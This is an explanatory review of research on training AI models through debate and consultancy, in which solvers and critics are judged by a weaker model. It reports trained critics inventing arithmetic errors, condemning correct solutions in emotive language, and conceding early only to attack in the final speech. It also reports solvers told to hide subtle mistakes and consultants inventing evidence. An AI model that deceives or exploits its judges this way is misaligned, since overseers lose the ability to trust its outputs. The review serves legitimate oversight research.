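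The critic's role is closer to a choice of side than the solver's, because the critic can either accept the solution or attack it. Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and pointing out only errors that changed the answer. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was right. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solver under both sets of instructions.

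Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, whichever instructions it had. The theory of cheap talk predicts this for an adviser who gains from only one verdict. If a critic attacks 98% of right solutions and every wrong one, an attack has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. This kind of training would therefore remove most of the information that Elasky and colleagues found in the stances of critics prompted to agree or disagree. The judge was already warned that the critic had orders to find flaws even in correct solutions. This warning was false under the honest-broker prompt at the start, but training made it nearly true.

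The critic stayed silent about correct solutions even though it could learn to recognize them. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded it in a separate run for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. In another run, they gave it an incentive to be honest by rewarding it whenever the judge reached the true verdict, but its reward rose only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. A critic with the right incentives still needs a judge that responds to what it says, and a frozen judge can't learn that the critic has become trustworthy.

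### Instructions to be wrong

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to deceive the judge with a wrong final answer and to hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. Its accuracy started much lower, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly, and its peak accuracy came close to an ordinary solver's. With the standard judge, this happened with and without a critic, although accuracy again fell less after the peak with one.

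The recovery is further evidence that right answers earned more reward early in training. But this was an easier test than the one Roger proposed. The solver gets no reward for following an instruction to be wrong, so even a small extra reward for right answers will eventually override the instruction. A bonus for wrong answers would stay in the reward throughout training, and the solver would ignore it only while right answers still earned more than wrong answers with the bonus.

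Training didn't stop a critic with similar instructions from misleading the judge. In runs with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason at length, researchers told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so because the judge accepted them. The solver's accuracy still improved. A solver has to be right to withstand honest scrutiny, but a critic can win without finding a real mistake if the judge is easily fooled.

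### When the critic beats the judge

A critic can exploit the judge just as a solver can. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. A solver that loses whatever it writes gains nothing by being right, so it stops learning from the debate. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced through penalties. They think that exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. The drawback is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

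Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss as a close parallel, got a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on true answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In debates with a second round, the critic would first agree that a solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

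The proposer improved even though its judge got worse because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem, so its success depended on whether right attempts scored higher than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of proposals are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct only 42% of the time, but it still accepts right proposals more often than wrong ones, by 20 percentage points. Harsh criticism that lowers every score can leave this difference intact, whereas the tricks in Kenton's baseline raised the scores of wrong solutions in particular.

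The published comparison comes from a single random seed, so it's better evidence of what a critic can learn than of how much debate helps. The setups also differed in how much the models had left to learn. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems when training began, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver and critic that Kenton and colleagues trained both had more to learn.

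### Picking the best of many attempts

Training is expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) approximated it with best-of-n selection. The model writes n solutions, and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. Raising n applies more pressure to win without changing the model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, so they could vary the pressure on solver and critic separately. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs, and Sonnet usually got them wrong.

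When the solver only had to convince the judge, more selection raised its win rate on programming questions but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic reversed the decline on programming and helped with the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no further measurable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

Roger has pointed out that best-of-N is a little like giving the consultant a perfect model of the judge, because it uses the judge's actual scores on the same question. The fall in accuracy on programming questions fits his noisy model, in which being able to predict the judge this well makes the consultant's choice much less reliable. On the puzzles, right answers must have scored far enough above wrong ones to still be selected.

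In other ways best-of-N is too mild, because it can only select behaviour that the model already produces and can't carry a trick from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues found that success at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than success at getting true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Impersonating the judge, for example, works on any problem. This may explain why an untrained critic was enough for the Arcadia team, while a frozen critic, which can't adapt when the solver finds a new trick, did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues.

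### Earlier training on assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, describes an earlier approach in which the researchers assigned the sides. They trained Llama 3 8B as a debater and, separately, as a consultant on two-answer questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so they trained it on human verdicts to treat a consultant as equally likely to be right or wrong, which is essentially Roger's rule for scoring an open consultant.

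Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training made no clear difference. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this drop was barely significant, and its second speech mostly repeated the quotations from its first. The debaters' success carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, so the consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

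Since nobody chose a side, these results can't show which answer a trained consultant would defend, but they do show how it would be rewarded for each choice. Judges were right in 68% of consultancies, so right answers won about 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and training didn't noticeably change this. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used questions from the same collection, training seems to have removed much of that advantage. The results may differ because Arnesen's judge could tell which quotations were genuine, whereas Wen's model could invent evidence that a hurried evaluator failed to check. If a consultant can't fake evidence, there should be a limit to how much training can improve its case for a wrong answer.

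### Many answers, and no measure of belief

The solvers in the mathematics experiments could give any answer, rather than choosing between two sides. This makes a choice less reliable if the solver can predict the judge, because it can search many wrong answers for the most convincing one. Suppose that in Roger's noisy model the right answer has the same small average lead over each wrong one. A consultant that foresees all the noise defends the right answer 56% of the time when there is one wrong answer, but only about 13% when there are nine.

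Accuracy figures also don't settle Roger's question, which was about belief. When the baseline solver's accuracy fell, it may have known the right answer and defended another one, which would be a choice against its own belief. Or it may have stopped working the problems out because persuasion was enough. In that case it would have no belief worth revealing, and a judge would gain little by making it honest.

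A model's belief may be difficult to read from its internals. Wen and colleagues tried the kind of probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs written by a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used a simpler method to study how RLHF affects an assistant's regard for the truth. The paper estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, then compared those beliefs with what the assistant claimed, before and after RLHF.

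Researchers could make the same comparison with a consultant that chooses between two answers. Throughout training, they could record which answer it considers more likely when no judge is involved, then let it choose which one to argue to a judge. If the two choices increasingly differed, the consultant would be learning to pick the answer it can argue more persuasively. If they kept matching while accuracy fell, training would be damaging what the consultant knows, or what it reports even in private. Researchers could then add Roger's bonus for wrong answers to measure how strong a preference for misleading the judge the reward could overcome.
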